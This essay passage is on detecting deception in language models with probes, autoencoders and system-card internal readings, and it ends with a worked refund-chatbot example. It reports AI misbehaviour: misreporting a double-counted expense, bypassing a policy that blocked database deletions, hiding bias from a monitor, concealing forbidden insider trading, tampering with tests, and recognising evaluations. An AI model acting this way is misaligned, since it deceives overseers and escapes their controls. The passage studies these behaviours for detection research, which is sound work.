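Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features much as transcoders do, can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. But most of their features correspond to single concepts at best. One feature is active when a model flatters its user, yet a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. A "deception" feature could likewise reflect a way of writing rather than a thought about deceiving. Reasoning traces are already written in sentences and sometimes mention goals, but they are often unfaithful and leave out a lot.

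None of these methods reliably identifies goals, which is a serious gap for lie detection. Researchers can train truth probes on lists of true and false statements, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals.

Chalmers also points out that a system may have infinitely many beliefs, since anyone who believes it is raining arguably also believes it is raining or snowing, and so on for every alternative. A log would have to omit most of them, perhaps by covering only occurrent attitudes, meaning those active at the time. Many philosophers think a thought's content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so activations alone may not be enough to identify it.

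Chalmers's notion of attitudes, like his notion of quasi-beliefs, doesn't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This notion is sensible for predicting behaviour, but it weakens what a log could show about lying. Nobody would call a thermostat a liar if its display were stuck at 70 while its sensor registered 60, even though it would have a goal and display a falsehood.

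### Deciding which answers are lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect deception directly with linear probes. In one of their tests, a model plays a trading bot that receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Researchers measure a probe's performance in such a test by the share of deceptive answers it flags and the share of honest answers it flags by mistake. To calculate these rates, they must first sort the answers into deceptive and honest ones.

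Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet confidently label a model's answers as strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Researchers would have to assume something about what the model believes and intends, which is what they wanted the detector to reveal.

An apparent deception may be a reflex or a learned habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, without any plan to fool the predator. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to playing in the garden. Its owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities,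 while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have planned to hide its bias from the monitor, or just acquired a habit of criticising some applicants.

The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty test, the model is cast as a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure facility, and the president asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. MASK's rule counts the agent's reply as dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. The same objection applies to the trading-bot scenario.

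When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt may have made Gemini really believe that it was Qwen, in which case its answer was false but not a lie.

We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure what it believes and what it wants. If the model only produces text, we also can't catch it doing something that contradicts what it says. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying agents, which might tamper with a program's tests and then claim that the program works.

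Researchers could try to detect only whether a model believes its statement to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could instead label an answer as deceptive only if the model wrote in its trace that it meant to deceive. A detector trained on those cases might recognise only written plans to deceive, and reasoning traces may become less informative as models improve.

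Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that a detector works on strategic deception, though they don't claim that detectors will fail. Some uses don't require showing this. For example, a company could train a detector to predict something the company can check, such as whether an agent will tamper with tests, without deciding whether the agent means to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that this would be useful, though success at predicting tampering might not carry over to other kinds of deception.

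### Internal readings in system cards

Developers already use internal readings to assess new models and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, researchers used a natural language autoencoder to try to understand the model's "intent" without relying on its written reasoning. The autoencoder translates the activations at each token into a short English description. A Claude-based investigator looked for discrepancies between these descriptions and what Opus 5 had written, and people reviewed a summary of its findings. The researchers chose transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so the results don't show how common such discrepancies are.

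In one transcript, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that adding two charges would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and mention the overlap. An autoencoder's descriptions of its activations at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Opus 5's final report gave the double-counted total and left out the overlap. The description fits that report better than the written reasoning does, so reading the activations was informative. But the autoencoder generated the wording, and Anthropic reports no experiment that altered these activations to see whether Opus 5 would then mention the overlap.

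In another transcript, a policy blocked Opus 5 from deleting database rows, and the model used a workaround without asking. Anthropic took the descriptions to suggest that the model believed the user had already approved the deletion, though the user had not. If Anthropic is right, the model made a mistake rather than knowingly defying anyone. If the activations represented only a convenient excuse, the model may have known that it had no permission. Researchers could test this by telling the model that nobody had approved the deletion and seeing whether it still went ahead.

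Anthropic is more cautious about interpreting notes that the model left for its future sessions. The descriptions included the term "self-preservation" for this behavior, but they were consistently in the third person, and Anthropic did not take them to express a desire to survive. This is Chalmers's distinction between having a concept active and having a goal.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes from internal analyses that while the model takes some reckless actions, it is aware that they are transgressive. "Aware" could mean that the network represents the action as forbidden, or that the model knows it is doing wrong. Internal analyses support the first claim much more directly than the second.

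Several cards also use internal readings to check whether a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. When researchers inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, the newsletter thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. So the representations affect what the model does, but it could still be responding to signs of a test without intending to fool anyone, as an opossum does when it plays dead in response to a threat.

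The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Opus 5 before its release, warned that good behaviour in its tests might not carry over to real use, since a model may recognise a test and act on this without mentioning it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the evaluators of that earlier model were largely models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same could be true of a Claude-based investigator that examines Opus 5.

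### A false answer about a refund

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers customers under the name Maya. A customer asks about her refund, and the chatbot replies, "Our system shows that your refund went out this morning." The model's input includes an order page, which wrongly lists the refund as sent, and a payment record, which correctly lists it as on hold. A deception detector flags the reply. The table gives five possible explanations and a test for each.

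| Explanation | What would be happening | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | The model believes that the refund is on hold and wants the customer to think otherwise | Change what it could gain by misleading her. It should stop when there is nothing to gain |
| Role-play | The model treats Maya as a character and the conversation as an exercise | Remove the name and say that the customer is real. The model should mention the hold |
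| A quoted falsehood | The model is only repeating what the order page lists | Ask it whether the order page is correct. It should say that the payment record disagrees |
| Information the system doesn't act on | Some activations carry "on hold", but nothing the model does depends on them | Ask for a private note to the accounts team, then alter those activations. The note should stay the same |
| Detector error | The detector responds to something else, such as a soothing tone | Run it on many true answers in the same style. It should fire on those too |

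Changing the payment record and comparing the replies would not distinguish a lying model from one that ignored the record. Either model would say that the refund had gone out, whether it had or was still on hold. The private note helps to separate them, because a model that is misleading only the customer would have no reason to mislead the accounts team.

Even if the note correctly says that the refund is on hold, the model might have consulted the payment record only when it wrote the note. Researchers should therefore also vary the incentives. In some runs, they could tell the model that managers rank it by customer satisfaction. In others, the customer could say she has the payment record in front of her. A reflex would be a much less plausible explanation if the model gave the false reply only when it was likely to please and fool her, and adapted in the same way with other customers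 and other falsehoods.

The reply quotes a falsehood but is literally true, because the order page does list the refund as sent. If the model chose this wording to mislead the customer, it deceived the customer without lying, as Mary deceived John when she told him about Valentino's illness. A detector that looked only for false statements might miss this.

A deception detector can also err during role-play. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a feature that was active for texts about scams and false identities. It was also active when a user asked the model to role-play for harmless call-centre training. In another prompt, it became active at an instruction to write empathetic, professional emails, before any mention of misleading people. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been considering whether the role-play was deceptive, but could not rule out that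 the model regarded it as deceptive. A detector built on this feature might flag Maya's true answers as well.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. For example, a detector might flag 90 per cent of lies and 1 per cent of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 answers it would flag 90 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be for lies. If researchers had labelled role-play as lying when they tested the detector, the rates of 90 and 1 per cent would be unreliable.

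### If activations are subpersonal

Most of these tests concern what the model says and does as circumstances change, which is the evidence an interpretationist would use anyway. Even a representationalist who thought the detector had found a belief would need these tests, because a model can believe that the refund is on hold without intending to mislead the customer about it.

Subpersonal states can be good predictors. If a recording of a driver's brain activity shows that she is about to fall asleep, that is a reason to stop the car, whatever she believes or intends. Likewise, without deciding whether the model had lied, the shop could hold back the reply about the refund, have someone check the payment record and look for similar replies.

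But a reading is not testimony, because an activation isn't addressed to anyone and nobody vouches for it, even when an autoencoder turns it into a sentence such as "the grader likely won't care". When someone confesses to a lie, we can ask what she meant and hold her to it. A reading also doesn't prove intent, since role-play, an unused record or a faulty detector could produce the same alarm. The shop can correct the customer's information on the strength of the payment record alone, but it would need the results of the other tests as well to accuse the model of trying to deceive her.
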